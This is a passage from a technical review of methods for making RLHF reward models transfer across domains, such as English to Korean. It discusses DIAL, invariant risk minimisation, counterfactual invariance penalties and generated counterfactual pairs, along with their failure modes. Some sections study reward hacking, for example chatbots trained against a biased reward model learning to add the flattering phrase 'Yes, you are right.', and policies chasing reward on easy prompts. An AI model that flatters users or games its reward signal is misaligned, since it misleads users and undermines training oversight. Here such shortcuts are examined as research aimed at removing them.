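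Another experiment compared unlabelled with labelled Korean text. A model trained on English and Korean labels performed better than DIAL with the same amount of unlabelled Korean text, but the gap narrowed as the amount grew. Wu and Choudhury think the labelled model levels off while DIAL keeps improving its alignment. However, if the Korean texts are translations of the labelled English ones, adding more also adds exact counterparts, and ordinary Korean text might help less.

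### Adapting the reward model during reinforcement learning

In the reinforcement learning experiment discussed earlier, Wu and Choudhury used DIAL to adapt the reward model to a chatbot's changing responses.

Wu and Choudhury used XSTest, a set of questions that test whether a chatbot can distinguish dangerous requests from those that only sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process. They trained the chatbot, an instruction-tuned Gemma-2b, on 227 of these prompts for 20 rounds with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. After each round, DIAL adapted the reward model to 227 new responses. To measure the chatbot's actual progress, they had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct judge whether each response complied or refused, then counted how often that was the right choice.

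Averaged over three seeds, the chatbot improved faster with DIAL than with a fixed reward model and did better on held-out prompts. It's unclear whether matching was responsible, because the fixed reward model trained for only one epoch, while the adapted one trained further in every round. DIAL's objective includes the preference loss on the source pairs, so the adapted model also trained more on labelled data. A run with the same extra training and a domain weight of zero would separate the effect of matching from that of the extra training, but Wu and Choudhury don't report one. They also halved the learning rates every five rounds in the DIAL runs, and say that the same schedule didn't improve the runs with the fixed reward model.

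XSTest is a good first test because right and wrong are easy to measure, but this also makes it unlike most uses of reward models. A chatbot only has to choose between complying and refusing, which it can learn from a coarse signal. The experiment doesn't show whether repeated adaptation would preserve finer distinctions, such as the difference between an adequate explanation and a very good one.

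### Follow-up work

All of DIAL's results come from one research team and from models with two billion parameters. Each run took less than 24 hours on one GPU, so a replication would be affordable, but a limited search up to October 2026 found no independent replication and no later paper that uses DIAL as a baseline. Researchers still encounter the problem DIAL addresses. *SDiaReward* (2026), on reward models for spoken dialogue, reports that scripted responses get lower scores than natural ones even when they are the correct choice, and leaves domain-invariant alignment to future work. Such an offset matters when a developer compares scores across domains.

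In *CleanRM*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) apply the Wasserstein distance to a different problem, preference labels that are partly wrong. They use a small set of clean labels to estimate how likely each noisy label is to be wrong. They match the joint distribution of texts and preferences because, they argue, matching preferences alone could produce the right overall proportions while pairing preferences with unrelated texts. DIAL has a corresponding weakness, since its critic compares the features of texts without their preferences. Joint matching requires some reliable labels, so DIAL would need a small number from the target domain to use it.

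The later study closest to DIAL's setting is *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026). Like DIAL, it used labelled source data and unlabelled target data, partly from the same Reddit dataset. Its models had seven and eight billion parameters. It did not try to match features, and its most successful method was pseudo-labelling, in which a larger model writes a response to each target prompt and training treats that response as better than the original.

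Karouzos and colleagues saw the largest effect when they moved from summaries of Reddit posts to summaries of news articles. A language-model judge compared Llama-3.1-8B's summaries with the reference summaries. On news, the model won 36% of the comparisons after fine-tuning on Reddit summaries and 83% after fine-tuning on the larger model's news summaries. A tenth of those news summaries gave about the same result. To check whether the larger model's general quality explained the gain, the researchers also had it summarize the Reddit posts. Training on those summaries gave only 44% on news, so most of the benefit came from having examples in the target domain.

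The trade-off was less varied summaries. The model began to use the same template for unrelated articles, and a measure of how much its summaries of one article differ in meaning fell from 0.46 after fine-tuning on Reddit summaries to below 0.1 with the offline preference methods.

These win rates measure the summaries a model writes, while DIAL's accuracies measure how well a reward model ranks, so we can't use them to tell which method is better. But pseudo-labelling needs only the same unlabelled prompts as DIAL and access to a stronger model, which most developers had by 2026. DIAL's experiments don't include a pseudo-labelling baseline, although Wu and Choudhury could have labelled the target pairs with Gemma-2-9b-it, a stronger model they already had.

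## Other kinds of invariance in reward models

DIAL compares where the texts of two domains lie in feature space, regardless of which texts people prefer. It therefore can't detect when readers in one domain reward something, such as length, that readers in the other ignore. Two other kinds of invariance address this problem. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) requires the same reward head to be the best choice in every training domain, while counterfactual invariance requires a response's score to stay the same when only an irrelevant attribute changes. Neither can rely on unlabelled target text alone, because IRM needs preference labels from at least two domains and counterfactual invariance needs someone to name the irrelevant attribute.

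### Two forums that disagree about length

Suppose two forums both have pairs of answers in which one answer is accurate and the other inaccurate, and one is long and the other short. In each forum, the accurate answer is the long one in half the pairs. Readers in forum A like long answers, but readers in forum B don't care about length. The table shows how often readers choose the accurate answer.

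| | Forum A | Forum B |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate answer is long | 95% | 70% |
| Accurate answer is short | 45% | 70% |
| All pairs | 70% | 70% |

A reward model trained on forum A's labels gives length a weight of 1.57 and accuracy a weight of 1.37, so it always picks the long answer. It matches readers' choices on 75% of the pairs in forum A and 50% in forum B. A model that used only accuracy would match them on 70% in both forums.

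Matching the features doesn't help here, because accuracy and length have the same distribution in both forums. Every distance between the domains is already zero, so the network keeps length. But if the two answers in each of forum B's pairs were about equally long, the domain loss would push the network to drop length, even if readers in both forums valued it.

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) keeps accuracy and discards length. With accuracy as the only feature, the accurate answer wins 70% of the time in both forum A and forum B, so a weight of 0.85 is best in both. With length included, the best weight for length is 1.57 in forum A and 0 in forum B, so no single head is best in both. If users of both forums liked long answers equally, IRM would keep length. Requiring counterfactual invariance to length would discard length in either case, and it needs labels from only one forum.

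### The same best head in every domain

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, proposed IRM as a way to find what several biased datasets have in common. In the notation used so far, the features $h$ and the head $w$ meet the definition if

$$w \in \arg\min_{w'} \mathcal{L}_e(w', h) \quad \text{for every training domain } e.$$

For cross-entropy losses, including the preference loss, *Invariant Risk Minimization* gives an equivalent condition: where the features of two domains overlap, the same features must give the same label probabilities in both. This rules out conditional shift within the overlap. If English and Korean features never overlap and the head can be any function, the condition holds trivially. A linear head is more restrictive because the same weights must still be best for both languages.

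*Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) describes IRM as a problem with two levels. The outer level minimises the sum of the losses over all domains, as ordinary training does. The inner level admits only heads that minimise the loss in each domain separately. Solving this exactly is hard because every change to the features changes which heads are best. *Continual Invariant Risk Minimization* (2023) presents the usual approximation, IRMv1, which fixes the head and trains the features until that head is approximately locally optimal in each domain. For a reward model, we can multiply all scores by a factor $s$ and penalise any domain in which the loss would fall if $s$ moved away from 1:

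$$\min_\theta \sum_e \left[\mathcal{L}_e(r) + \lambda\left(\frac{d}{ds}\,\mathcal{L}_e(s\,r)\Big|_{s=1}\right)^2\right].$$

The model trained on forum A has a slope of 0 in forum A and 0.39 in forum B, where it is too confident that long answers win. The accuracy-only model has a slope of 0 in both forums. In this example, the two slopes can both be 0 only if length has zero weight, so the penalty selects the right feature, accuracy.

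IRM has only a small advantage over pooling the labels. Ordinary training on both forums gives accuracy a weight of 0.93 and length a weight of 0.62. The resulting model ranks every pair by accuracy and matches readers' preferences on 70% of pairs in both forums. It differs from the IRM model only in ranking the longer of two equally accurate answers higher.

IRM also needs enough domains. Suppose voters in forum A reward length but not bullet points, and voters in forum B reward bullet points but not length, to the same degree. If both attributes are equally common in both forums, a feature that adds them together predicts the votes equally well in each. IRM accepts this feature, although it would predict votes poorly in a third forum where voters reward neither. *Diagnosing and Rectifying Fake OOD Invariance* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) calls this fake invariance and attributes it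 to having fewer training domains than spurious features. The paper also cites findings that IRMv1 adapts poorly to deep networks.

With non-linear predictors, the objective may not reveal a failure. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) considers a predictor that matches the truly invariant one on all but a fraction $p$ of the training inputs. Whatever it does on the rest, the variance of its error rates across domains is at most $p^2/4$, which is 0.0001 for $p = 0.02$. A new domain could consist mostly of inputs like those in the remaining 2%, where the two predictors can differ.

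### Equal rewards across groups of prompts

Zheng, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Generalization of Alignment with Human Preferences through Group Invariant Learning*, brought a related idea into RLHF. They left the reward model alone and constrained the chatbot, because reinforcement learning tends to collect reward on easy prompts and neglect hard ones. Their method has no domain labels. A classifier attached to the value network, which estimates future rewards, sorts the chatbot's responses into two groups so that their average returns differ as much as possible. The chatbot then trains to maximise

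$$\mathbb{E}[R] - \beta\,\mathrm{Var}(R_1, R_2),$$

where $R$ is the return and $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the average returns of the two groups. The method also relaxes the penalty for drifting from the starting model on responses that probably belong to the harder group.

The experiments used Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, 161,000 comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness, and a dataset of Reddit summaries. GPT-4 compared the results with those of standard reinforcement learning with a drift penalty. The table shows the percentages of wins and losses, and the rest are ties.

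| Test | Full method | Without group invariance |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 40.4 to 25.9 | 31.1 to 30.1 |
| Helpfulness | 29.5 to 6.7 | 23.4 to 19.5 |
| Summaries | 34.1 to 17.7 | 29.3 to 24.4 |

Most of the gain disappears without the group term, so the term evidently helped, though it is less clear why. The groups contain responses to different prompts, whose scores aren't directly comparable, so equal returns don't necessarily mean equal quality. The method also can't correct a reward model that misjudges one of the groups, because it takes the model's scores as given.

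### Counterfactual invariance and the origin of the labels

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, define the other notion. Let $Z$ be an attribute that shouldn't matter, and let $v(z)$ be the prompt and response as they would have been if $Z$ had been $z$ and everything else had stayed fixed. A reward model is counterfactually invariant to $Z$ if

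$$r(v(z)) = r(v(z')) \quad \text{for all } z, z'.$$

The definition applies to each response rather than to averages. It is also strict, because a model that is invariant to length must ignore whatever the extra length adds, such as a worked example that may make a longer answer more useful. Veitch and colleagues acknowledge that such a model excludes this information even when it would be useful in every domain.

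Ordinary data doesn't include the same answer at two lengths, so Veitch and colleagues looked for consequences of the definition that are testable with ordinary data. They found two, and which one applies depends on whether the text causes the label or vice versa.

When people read a text and then judge it, the text causes the label. An invariant score must be independent of $Z$ overall, provided nobody selected the data by label and attribute together. In forum A, a score for accuracy alone meets this condition, because long and short answers are accurate equally often. But it would fail a test of independence within each label. Among the winning answers, 63% of the long ones and 90% of the short ones are accurate, because a short answer seldom wins there unless it is accurate. Penalizing that difference would push the model away from the right solution.

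Suppose a company asks writers for one good and one bad answer to each question, and they make the good answer the longer one 80% of the time. Here the label comes first and shapes the text, so the right test is whether the score is independent of length within each label. An ideal score of 1 for good answers and 0 for bad ones passes this test. But it averages 0.8 for long answers and 0.2 for short ones, so a penalty on this gap would penalise it even though it ignores length. The model could equalise the averages by shrinking the score difference in pairs where the good answer is longer to a quarter of the difference in the other pairs, but this would discard real information about quality.

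Both tests can be used as penalties during training. The marginal penalty is the MMD between the score distributions for different values of $Z$. The conditional penalty is the sum of that distance computed separately for each label. The marginal penalty suits most human comparisons, because people read the responses before they choose. The conditional penalty suits pairs in which someone wrote or edited one response to be good and the other to be bad. It can also be the right choice when the pairs have been selected, for example if a curator keeps or drops them depending on both the label and the length.

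Veitch and colleagues tested this with BERT, an older language model, on Amazon reviews. In one dataset, they altered the words "the" and "a" to carry an irrelevant signal. The reviewer's rating shapes the review, so the conditional penalty was the right one. It reduced the share of predictions that flipped with the signal to 1.4%, compared with 2.8% for the marginal penalty at its best. Strong marginal penalties also hurt accuracy. On natural reviews where the label shaped the text, the marginal penalty made predictions more sensitive to irrelevant changes than they were with no penalty.

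### Independence is not enough

Choosing the right penalty doesn't ensure counterfactual invariance. Suppose a reward model scores long answers higher on half of all prompts and short answers higher on the other half, by the same amount. Its scores can be independent of length overall, even though changing an answer's length always changes its score. Fawkes and Evans (2023), in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, prove that no set of independences guarantees a minimum probability that a prediction stays the same when the attribute changes. In their simplest case, the output is binary and equals 1 half the time whatever the attribute, and the probability that it stays the same can be anything from 0 to 1.

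A reward model can also prefer longer answers even when its scores are uncorrelated with length. Suppose the answers to one prompt have 100 and 200 words and score 0 and 1, while the answers to another have 200 and 300 words and score $-1$ and 0. The average score is 0 at every length, so length and score are uncorrelated, but the longer answer scores higher for both prompts. The preference loss doesn't discourage this, because adding a constant to all the scores for one prompt leaves the loss unchanged. A test for length bias should therefore compare answers to the same prompt.

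Fawkes and Evans also show that exact invariance may be too strict a requirement. In almost all causal models with discrete variables, a function is invariant only if it uses no variable that the attribute affects. If the attribute affects every variable, an invariant score must be constant. Halving an answer's length changes most things about it, so in practice a reward model can probably be only approximately invariant to length.

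### Penalties on named shortcuts

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, applied the penalties of Veitch and colleagues to reward models. They divide responses into bins by the irrelevant attribute, such as ranges of length, and train with

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}} + \lambda \sum_{m,m'} \mathrm{MMD}\big(P_m(r), P_{m'}(r)\big),$$

where $P_m(r)$ is the distribution of scores in bin $m$. This is the marginal version. The conditional version treats preferred and rejected responses separately. Wang and colleagues justify only the marginal one by a causal diagram and include the other for practical reasons.

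Their clearest result concerns flattery. They took questions in which the user suggests an answer and added "Yes, you are right." to the preferred response 80% of the time and to the rejected response otherwise. They trained Llama-3 8B chatbots against the resulting reward models and sampled 50 responses to each test prompt. With an ordinary reward model, 92.7% of the prompts had the phrase in all 50 responses. The marginal penalty reduced this to 62.6% and the conditional penalty to 19.8%. The theory of Veitch and colleagues predicts this order, because the experimenters placed the phrase according to the label, as the company's writers did with length.

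In another experiment, Wang and colleagues filtered reviews so that every positive one mentioned a certain concept, such as food. The chatbot had to label each review as positive or negative. The table averages their results over three concepts per dataset. Accuracy is for reviews that mention the concept, and bias is the average size of the concept's effect on the chatbot's labels.

| Reviews | Ordinary: accuracy, bias | Marginal: accuracy, bias | Conditional: accuracy, bias |
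|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 70.1%, 13.9 | 97.7%, 3.8 | 98.6%, 0.6 |
| IMDB | 73.9%, 18.2 | 88.0%, 11.7 | 57.6%, 6.2 |
| Amazon | 67.0%, 9.9 | 65.3%, 2.3 | 82.4%, 1.8 |

According to the causal analysis, the conditional penalty should be right for all three datasets because reviewers' opinions shape what they write. It reduces bias the most, but on IMDB it brings accuracy close to chance. The causal analysis is useful for choosing a penalty that removes a bias, but someone still has to check what else the penalty removes. On a test of demographic discrimination, the marginal penalty had the best average score, 0.058, compared with 0.084 for the conditional penalty and 0.121 for the ordinary reward model.

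Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, handle several attributes at once. Their method, PRISM, measures length and variety of vocabulary directly and has GPT-4o rate other attributes, such as flattery, from 0 to 10. Its loss is

$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-) - \lambda_1 K\big) + \lambda_2 \sum_j \rho_j^2.$$

The kernel $K$ is close to 1 when the two responses have similar attributes and close to 0 when they differ. The model must therefore score the two responses further apart when a shortcut can't separate them. The second term penalises the correlation $\rho_j$ between the scores in a batch and each attribute $j$. Ye and colleagues never set $\lambda_1$ above 0.1, which makes the correction from any pair at most about 10% larger. The correlation term may therefore account for most of the method's effect.

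They trained Llama-3 8B models on a mixture of eight public preference datasets. On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, PRISM scores 87.8%, compared with 87.0% for the best competing method and an average of 84.7% over the four categories for an ordinary reward model on the same base model. On RM-Bench, which varies the style of the answers, PRISM averages 71.0% and the next best model 70.1%, though the models in that comparison had different training data.

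The RM-Bench scores also suggest that much of the bias remains. PRISM gets 90.6% right on the easy pairs, where style favours the correct answer, but 46.9% on the hard pairs, where style favours the wrong one. The hard-pair score is below chance, and one competitor reaches 53.0%. Ye and colleagues report near-zero correlations between PRISM's scores and length, tone and flattery on the same benchmark. Both results can hold because scores can be uncorrelated with an attribute across prompts while the model still favours that attribute within each pair.

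All these penalties depend on someone choosing the right attributes, because a penalty works the same way on a shortcut as on a quality that people value. For example, the attributes that GPT-4o rates for PRISM include helpfulness, which most people would consider a good reason to prefer an answer.

### Generated pairs instead of a penalty

A language model can write approximate counterfactuals, which makes it possible to train on individual pairs instead of matching distributions. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, do this with a method called Crome. They ask a language model which attributes should determine the quality of an answer, such as factual accuracy or relevance, so nobody has to list the irrelevant ones. Crome then adds two kinds of pairs to the human comparisons:

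1. The language model rewrites an answer to make one of the relevant attributes better or worse while changing as little else as possible. The better version gets the label "preferred".
2. Two existing answers are paired with an unrelated question and labelled a tie. Neither answers that question, so the reward model shouldn't favour the longer or better-formatted one.

For a tie with score difference $d$, the loss is

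$$-\tfrac12\big[\log\sigma(d) + \log\sigma(-d)\big],$$

which is lowest at $d = 0$, where it equals 0.69, and rises to 1.13 at $d = 2$. The formula for the total loss in the paper has a stray minus sign that would reward large differences on ties, so anyone who reimplements Crome should add this term to the preference loss.

Srivastava and colleagues used UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, with Gemini 2.0 Flash as the rewriter. They kept only generated pairs that an ordinary reward model ranked wrongly or with low confidence. With Gemma-2-9B as the base and the usual preference loss, Crome raised accuracy on RewardBench from 79.1% to 85.5%. RRM, an earlier method that also adds comparisons with answers to other questions, reached 83.5%. Crome's gain over RRM came mostly from safety, where it scored 10.9 points higher, but it scored 3.3 points lower than RRM on difficult chat questions.

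Part of the gain could come from the stronger language model's knowledge, since its rewrites amount to new labels. Srivastava and colleagues repeated the experiment with the weaker Gemma-3-27B as the rewriter and a version of the reward model that reads both answers together. Accuracy was 80.6% without added data, 82.5% with RRM and 85.2% with Crome. On reWordBench, which rewrites test inputs without changing their meaning, accuracy was 60.0%, 64.7% and 67.9%. So Crome doesn't depend on Gemini, though the weaker rewriter was still three times the size of the reward model.

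Every version of Crome with ties was more robust than a version with rewrites alone. Ties on unrelated questions worked best on RewardBench. On reWordBench, the best ties came from rewriting the worse answer until its content matched that of the better answer. This method is closer to a true counterfactual, but the language model has to change the content without changing the style.

### Known attributes and known domains

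Counterfactual invariance fits preference transfer best when developers know which attribute to ignore. Veitch and colleagues prove that, under conditions on how the data arose, the best invariant model for one domain is also the best invariant model for any domain that differs only in how the attribute correlates with the label. Label proportions must also stay the same, which paired comparisons guarantee. A reward model trained on forum A and made invariant to length would therefore suit forum B without any text from it. Generated pairs are better than a penalty when a language model can reliably change the attribute, because they constrain each response directly.

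A domain is usually not such an attribute. Veitch and colleagues give the example of reviews from different websites, where nobody would expect a review's quality to stay the same if it had appeared on another site. Moving a legal question from a British forum to an American one may change which answer is correct. Language is a partial exception, since a translation is an approximate counterfactual of the original answer. Developers can train a reward model to give two answers the same score difference in both languages. This training specifies exactly which texts correspond, whereas nothing ensures that DIAL's critic matches corresponding texts. But requiring equal score differences is appropriate only where readers of both languages share the same standards.

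IRM is the better fit when developers have labels from several domains and know only which domain each example came from. It can reject a feature whose relationship to the labels differs between domains, even if nobody has identified that feature. With one labelled source and an unlabelled target, developers can't compute the target loss that IRM needs. Feature matching is then the only one of the three notions that still applies, and it relies on its untested assumption about preferences.

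Developers with 100 labelled target pairs can also use them to estimate the IRM slope. For the model trained on forum A, the slope of 0.39 in forum B would have a standard error of about 0.10. That is precise enough to show that the model relies on something forum B's readers don't reward, but not to show that it is length.

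## What goes wrong in training

Even when readers in both domains share the same standards, training for invariance can produce a reward model that ranks target responses badly. Neither loss uses target labels, so both can look good while this happens. These failures have different causes, so a remedy for one may not help with another.

### Shortcuts that survive the matching

Wu and Choudhury built a toy task with a known shortcut. Each list names five foods, four from one category and one from another, and the right answer is the odd one out. In a list of cake, pie, ice cream, apple and cookies, the right answer is the apple. The foods come from five categories: desserts, fruits, sauces, vegetables and snacks. In the source data the four matching items always belong to the same category, say desserts, so a reward model can get every source list right with the rule "not a dessert". That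 rule doesn't identify the odd one out in target lists that contain four fruits.

Training on each category and testing on each of the others gives 20 transfers. DIAL did better than the source-only model in all of them. Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.2.

| Source | Target | Source-only | DIAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruits | Snacks | 0.091 | 0.455 |
| Vegetables | Desserts | 0.174 | 0.389 |
| Snacks | Sauces | 0.248 | 0.683 |
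| Desserts | Sauces | 0.400 | 0.743 |
| Vegetables | Fruits | 0.708 | 0.756 |
| Average of all 20 | | 0.318 | 0.559 |

The shortcut only partly explains the source-only results. Suppose a model trained on fruits strictly applies the rule "not a fruit" to lists of four desserts and one odd item, which is equally likely to come from any other category. In a quarter of the lists the odd item is a fruit, so the model rejects the right answer. In the rest, no item is a fruit, so the model has to guess and is right one time in five. Its accuracy would be 15%, about half the actual average. A graded version of the rule, in which the model picks the least fruit-like item, explains more. Vegetables resemble fruits, so in a list of four vegetables and a sauce, the model would correctly pick the sauce. This is probably why the source-only model does best when transferring between fruits and vegetables,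 where DIAL also adds the least.

DIAL can weaken the shortcut without labels because the shortcut's frequency differs between the domains. If all five items in each list serve as responses, 80% of the source items are desserts, compared with 5% of the items in the fruit lists. A feature that records "dessert" therefore has a very different distribution in the two domains, and the domain loss pushes the network to drop it. The feature "odd one out" applies to 20% of the items in both domains. DIAL still gets 44% of the target lists wrong on average. Wu and Choudhury don't report how well a model trained on target labels does on this task, so some of those errors may reflect the limits of a model of this size.

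They also describe a variant on which DIAL could fail. The source lists have four fruits and a vegetable, and the target lists have four vegetables and a fruit. The network could align the features of fruits and vegetables while the reward head learns the rule "not a fruit", which is wrong for every target list.

The number of wrong items used in training determines whether the domain loss would allow this. If each list contributes the right item and one wrong item, both domains are half fruits and half vegetables. A feature that records only "fruit" or "vegetable" then has the same distribution in both domains, so the loss does not penalize it. If each list contributes all five items, the source is 80% fruits and the target is 20% fruits, so the feature's distributions no longer match. Ordinary preference data lack this protection because each pair has one winner and one loser.

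Wu and Choudhury suggest more varied target data as a remedy, so that the network has to represent whether an item fits its list instead of which category it belongs to. For example, suppose half of the target lists had four sauces and a dessert. With one right and one wrong item per list, only a quarter of the target items would be fruits, compared with half in the source, so the "fruit" feature would no longer match between source and target.

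But they don't report testing this remedy, which assumes that the developer can choose the target data. Someone who needs a reward model for Korean legal questions can collect more such questions, but adding questions on other subjects changes the domain that the network has to match. Variety also doesn't help against a shortcut that is equally common in both domains, as length was in the two forums of the previous section.

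### Lost information and partial overlap

To make two domains indistinguishable, a network has to discard whatever distinguished them, which may include information it needs to predict the labels. Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019), in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations*, give an example in which each input has two coordinates and the label depends only on the sign of the second. The coordinates have opposite signs in the source and the same sign in the target, so a network that keeps both can tell the domains apart perfectly. If it keeps only one, whichever it is, its features are perfectly invariant and it can still label the source without error. A classifier trained on the source then has a target error of 0 if the network kept the second coordinate and 1 if it kept the first.

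For a reward model, the first coordinate could be length and the second accuracy, if accurate answers are short in the source domain and long in the target. Length is then a perfect substitute for accuracy in the source, so the network can drop accuracy without increasing the preference loss.

Johansson and colleagues derive a bound that includes this cost. If $\ell$ is the loss on a single prediction and $M$ is its largest possible value, then

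$$\epsilon_T \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_S\big[w(h)\,\ell\big] + M\, d_{\text{supp}} + \eta.$$

The weight $w(h)$ is $P_T(h)/P_S(h)$ wherever the source has enough examples to learn from, and 1 elsewhere. The term $d_{\text{supp}}$ measures how much larger the target's share of examples is than the source's in regions where the source has few examples and the target has more. The last term, $\eta$, is the extra target error caused by discarded information. It is zero if the network discards nothing, but it can't be computed without target labels. This bound only requires the source to cover the target, whereas the earlier bounds require the two distributions to be equal.

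Suppose the labelled source is a legal forum with equal numbers of questions about rent, employment and divorce, and the target forum has only questions about rent. The source covers the target, so $d_{\text{supp}}$ is zero and ordinary training should work, perhaps with more weight on rent. Matching the two forums' feature distributions exactly would give two thirds of the target's rent answers the features of employment and divorce answers. A reward model that judged rent answers correctly before matching could easily be worse after it.

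Johansson and colleagues created this situation with MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The source contained all ten digits, and they removed more and more digits from the target. DANN, the domain classifier with gradient reversal, did steadily worse as they did so, even though a model trained only on the source needs no adaptation here. In a harder version, they placed the target digits over colour photographs. DANN helped when few digits were missing, but eventually did no better than the source-only model.

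These experiments show that matching domains that overlap only partly can hurt performance on the target domain, but they don't show that information was lost. Johansson and colleagues froze DANN's features and refitted the final predictor on target labels, and it did almost as well as a network trained entirely on target labels. The features therefore still distinguished the digits, but DANN had placed some digits where the predictor trained on source labels misclassified them. A developer with target labels can correct this kind of error by refitting the predictor, but refitting can't recover information that the features no longer contain.

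One proposed remedy is to penalise the features only where target examples lie outside the region the source covers, but that region is hard to estimate with thousands of features. When the topics are known, a simpler option is to have the critic compare examples only within the same topic, such as rent questions with other rent questions, while the preference loss still uses all the labelled pairs.

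One proposed way to limit the loss of information is to add a reconstruction loss, which requires that the input can be approximately rebuilt from the features. Training a language model to keep predicting text while it learns preferences has a similar purpose. Both remedies have to be compromises, because features that preserve everything about a text also preserve its language.

### Target accuracy that peaks early

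Zhao and colleagues tracked DANN's accuracy during training on the digit image datasets MNIST, USPS and SVHN. In all four transfers they plotted, target accuracy rose quickly for fewer than ten iterations and then gradually declined. Source accuracy kept rising, so a developer who saw only that measure would have kept training.

They attribute the decline to differences in how common each digit is in the collections. Under their lower bound, these differences raise the minimum error when the features match closely. To test this, they exaggerated the differences. In one experiment, they kept only zeros and ones and removed 70% of the zeros from the source. If the two digits were equally common before, zeros then made up 23% of the source and 50% of the target. By the earlier counting argument, the source and target error rates would sum to at least 0.27 if the features matched perfectly. The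 decline was steeper than in the original experiments, as the theory predicts, and much larger than the variation between five runs.

The original curves alone would be weaker evidence, because a network can also lose accuracy on new data by overfitting the source. The plots show the unadapted model's accuracy only as a horizontal line, so its accuracy can't be compared over the same number of iterations. The steeper decline on the unbalanced data makes it less likely that overfitting is the whole explanation.

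Reward models trained on complete pairs avoid this cause, because each pair has one winner and one loser in both domains. They can still overalign if the domains differ in topic or in the range of answer quality. Wu and Choudhury trained DIAL for two to ten passes over the data, depending on the task, but don't show how its target accuracy changed during training, so it may or may not have had a similar peak. Lowering the domain weight or stopping earlier would reduce the risk, but choosing the weight or the stopping point requires some estimate of target accuracy.

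### Adversarial training that doesn't settle

A critic and a feature extractor can keep undoing each other's progress. Let $u$ be the gap between the average source feature and the average target feature, and let $a$ be the slope of a linear critic, so that the critic's score difference is $au$. The critic changes $a$ to raise this product and the extractor changes $u$ to lower it. If both take a step of size $\mu$ at the same time, the updates are

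$$u \leftarrow u - \mu a, \qquad a \leftarrow a + \mu u.$$

The solution is $u = a = 0$, but each step multiplies $u^2 + a^2$ by $1 + \mu^2$, so $u$ and $a$ slowly spiral away from it. With $\mu = 0.1$, their distance from the solution grows by 64% in 100 steps. With $\mu = 0.01$, it grows by only 5% in 1,000 steps, which amount to the same total movement. Weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step, also helps. With $\mu = 0.1$, shrinking both numbers by a little more than 0.5% per step makes them spiral inward.

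DIAL's training is more complicated because it updates the critic several times per iteration and penalises its slope, but Wu and Choudhury needed the same two fixes, weight decay and a lower learning rate. They normally trained the language model with a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-5}$ and no weight decay. For the transfer from formal to informal English, they added a weight decay of 0.01 to keep training stable, which didn't improve the source-only model. For the transfer from ten labelled examples, they cut the learning rate to a fifth of its standard value.

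Some instability may have remained. On one of the three draws of ten examples, DIAL's standard error over three seeds was 0.042, compared with 0.011 for the source-only model. On the other two draws, DIAL varied no more than the source-only model. Wu and Choudhury list possible instability as a limitation and call for methods without an adversary. MMD and CORAL are existing methods that don't use one.

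Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Adversarial Regularization for Offline Preference Optimization*, used adversarial training for a different purpose, to keep a chatbot's hidden states close to those of a frozen copy of the starting model. They fine-tuned chatbots directly on the preference pairs in UltraFeedback, without a separate reward model. Their method, GANPO, trains two classifiers, called discriminators, on the hidden states, one for preferred responses and one for rejected ones.

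Several measures were meant to stabilise training. Each discriminator scores a hidden state relative to the average score of the other model's states, and a running mean over batches keeps these averages steady. Spectral normalisation, which divides a weight matrix by the most it can stretch any vector, limits how sharply the outputs of parts of the discriminators can change with their inputs. The discriminators' learning rate is also half the chatbot's. In DIAL, the critic's learning rate is twice the language model's, which makes sense for a Wasserstein critic because a stronger critic provides a better gradient.

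GANPO raised Gemma2-2B's length-adjusted win rate from 27.8% to 29.7% and made training less than 4% longer, but with another preference loss it made training 50% longer. Jiang and colleagues didn't test the stabilising measures one at a time, so it is unclear which ones mattered.

They match the chatbot to a copy of its own starting point, and they justify this measure more carefully than any other. They argue that a stronger teacher model would be too different from the chatbot, so the discriminators would quickly learn superficial differences in style and stop providing useful gradients. This measure is also the hardest to use for preference transfer. English and Korean texts are likely to differ at least as much as the chatbot and a stronger teacher at the start of training, and a developer who wants to match the two languages can't choose a closer target.

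### Domain information that remains

A domain classifier at chance level doesn't prove that the features are invariant. Suppose all source features are at 0, all target features are at 1, and the classifier calls anything above 0.5 "target". If the extractor moves the target features to $-1$, the classifier labels every example "source" and its accuracy falls to 50%. A new classifier with a threshold at $-0.5$ would separate the domains perfectly.

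The classifier may also be too simple. If the source features are at $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$ and the target features are at $(1,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$, a linear domain classifier minimizes its loss by giving every point a probability of one half. But the product of the two coordinates is 1 for every source point and $-1$ for every target point, so a small neural network could tell the domains apart without error.

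Elazar and Goldberg trained text classifiers against an adversary that tried to predict demographic attributes of a text's author (*Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, 2018). The adversary's accuracy fell to chance, but new classifiers trained on the trained networks' features could still recover the attributes. A text's language is much easier to detect than its author's demographics, so there is little reason to expect an adversary to remove it more thoroughly.

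GANPO provides indirect evidence that the adversary's design matters in current language models. With a shallow network as the discriminator, its adjusted win rate was 27.5%, slightly below the 27.8% achieved by training without an adversary. With a small Transformer that reads the hidden states of the whole response, the rate was 29.7%. DIAL's critic is also a shallow network and reads only one vector per response, so it may miss differences that another network would detect. However, a two-point difference on one benchmark is modest evidence.

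Domain information left in the features doesn't necessarily harm the ranking. If the reward head gives no weight to the direction that separates English from Korean, the separation has no effect on the scores. But the features still aren't invariant, so a developer can't credit invariance for a gain in accuracy or use a bound that assumes matched features. And if the developer later refits the head, the new head may use the leftover information.

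### Choosing settings without target labels

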